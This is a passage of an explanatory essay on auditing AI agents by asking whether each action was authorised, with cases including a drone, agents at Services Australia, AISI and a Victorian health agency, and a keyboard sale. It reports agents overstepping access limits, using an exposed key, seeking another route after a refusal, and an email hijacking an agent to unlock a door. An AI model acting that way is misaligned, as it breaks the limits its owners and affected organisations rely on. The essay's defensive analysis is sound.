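An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by asking whether the action was authorised instead of whether it was intended. In the playground case, the operator could sign a short permission before takeoff that names the drone, the delivery address, a time window and the current list of no-fly zones. If the operator also anchors the permission before the flight, nobody can change the limits afterwards without an auditor noticing.

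The auditor then checks the signature, confirms that the permission was in force at 14:02, and compares its limits with the neighbour's video. The flight was unauthorised whether a transmitter, a broken module or the planner caused it, so the school gets this answer without waiting for anyone to find out which.

It may not need the cause to claim compensation either. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, software can count as a product whose maker is liable without fault (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*).

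For a language-model agent, Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer, rather than the model, decide whether to authorise each action and record the decision, the policy version and any human approval. Refusals should stay visible too, because an agent may look for another route after being refused, much as the model did at Services Australia.

The test gives clear answers only where someone set clear limits beforehand.

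| Case | Limits set beforehand | Was the action authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone over the school | signed list of no-fly zones | no |
| Services Australia | the task called for published statistics, and the portal restricted access | no |
| AISI's exercise | no explicit rules about conduct on the internet, but GitHub had its own terms | unclear under the task, no under GitHub's terms |
| Victorian health agency | an exposed access key and an unclear access policy | unclear |
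| Keyboard sale | a standing permission set to "Always" | apparently yes, though the owner didn't want it |

Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing online. Anthropic also didn't specify in its instructions which systems were in scope. Jenkins and colleagues argue that without explicit boundaries, an organisation can't measure compliance or attribute faults. Writing limits down after an incident doesn't help, because each party can choose the ones that suit it.

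The AISI case also shows that an action may need permission from two parties. AISI allowed its agents onto the internet, but it could not permit them to break GitHub's rules. Similarly, Ana can authorise her robot to leave the house, but not to enter a neighbour's garage.

The Victorian case comes from the same review that uncovered the Services Australia access. OpenAI's agents found a key that the health agency had left exposed and used it to retrieve survey statistics. IT-Online reports that it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, since that depends on the agency's policies. The fact that the key worked doesn't prove that anyone had decided to give the agents access.

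#### Authorised but harmful

Broad permissions make the test easy to pass and nearly useless. The "Always" permission technically authorised the keyboard sale, but a permission to sell for at least $700 and to ask before sharing an address would have excluded it. Narrow permissions take more effort to write and interrupt the owner more often.

A hijacked agent can also stay within its limits. If Ana has signed a permission to unlock the door for 60 seconds for deliveries, a burglar's email can make the agent unlock it. Every signature is valid and no rule is broken. A series of permitted steps can likewise cause harm without breaking a rule, unless someone has written a rule about the combination.

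Some harm comes from doing nothing. Rose's robot did not exceed its permissions when it failed to call for help after she fell. An auditor could apply the test only if the robot were also given written duties, such as calling for help within a minute of detecting a fall.

The test also depends on accurate evidence about the action itself. Without the neighbour's video, an auditor would have only the drone's log. If false GPS signals had shifted the logged position outside the zone, the auditor would conclude that the flight was authorised. Anyone who steals the operator's private key can also sign any permission.

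Telling the agent its limits affects its behavior, as the reminders to Mythos 5 showed, but a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. Having a program outside the model enforce the limits is safer. For instance, a drone's flight controller could reject any route through a listed zone. That would prevent the planner's shortcut, but it wouldn't keep out a drone with a false position, because the flight controller would have the wrong position too.

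The operator still needs to know the cause before flying the rest of the fleet again. It would replace a faulty module, retrain a bad planner, or search for the transmitter sending false signals. Until the investigators can tell which it was, the operator has to treat every drone with the same module or planner, and every flight near the school, as a risk.
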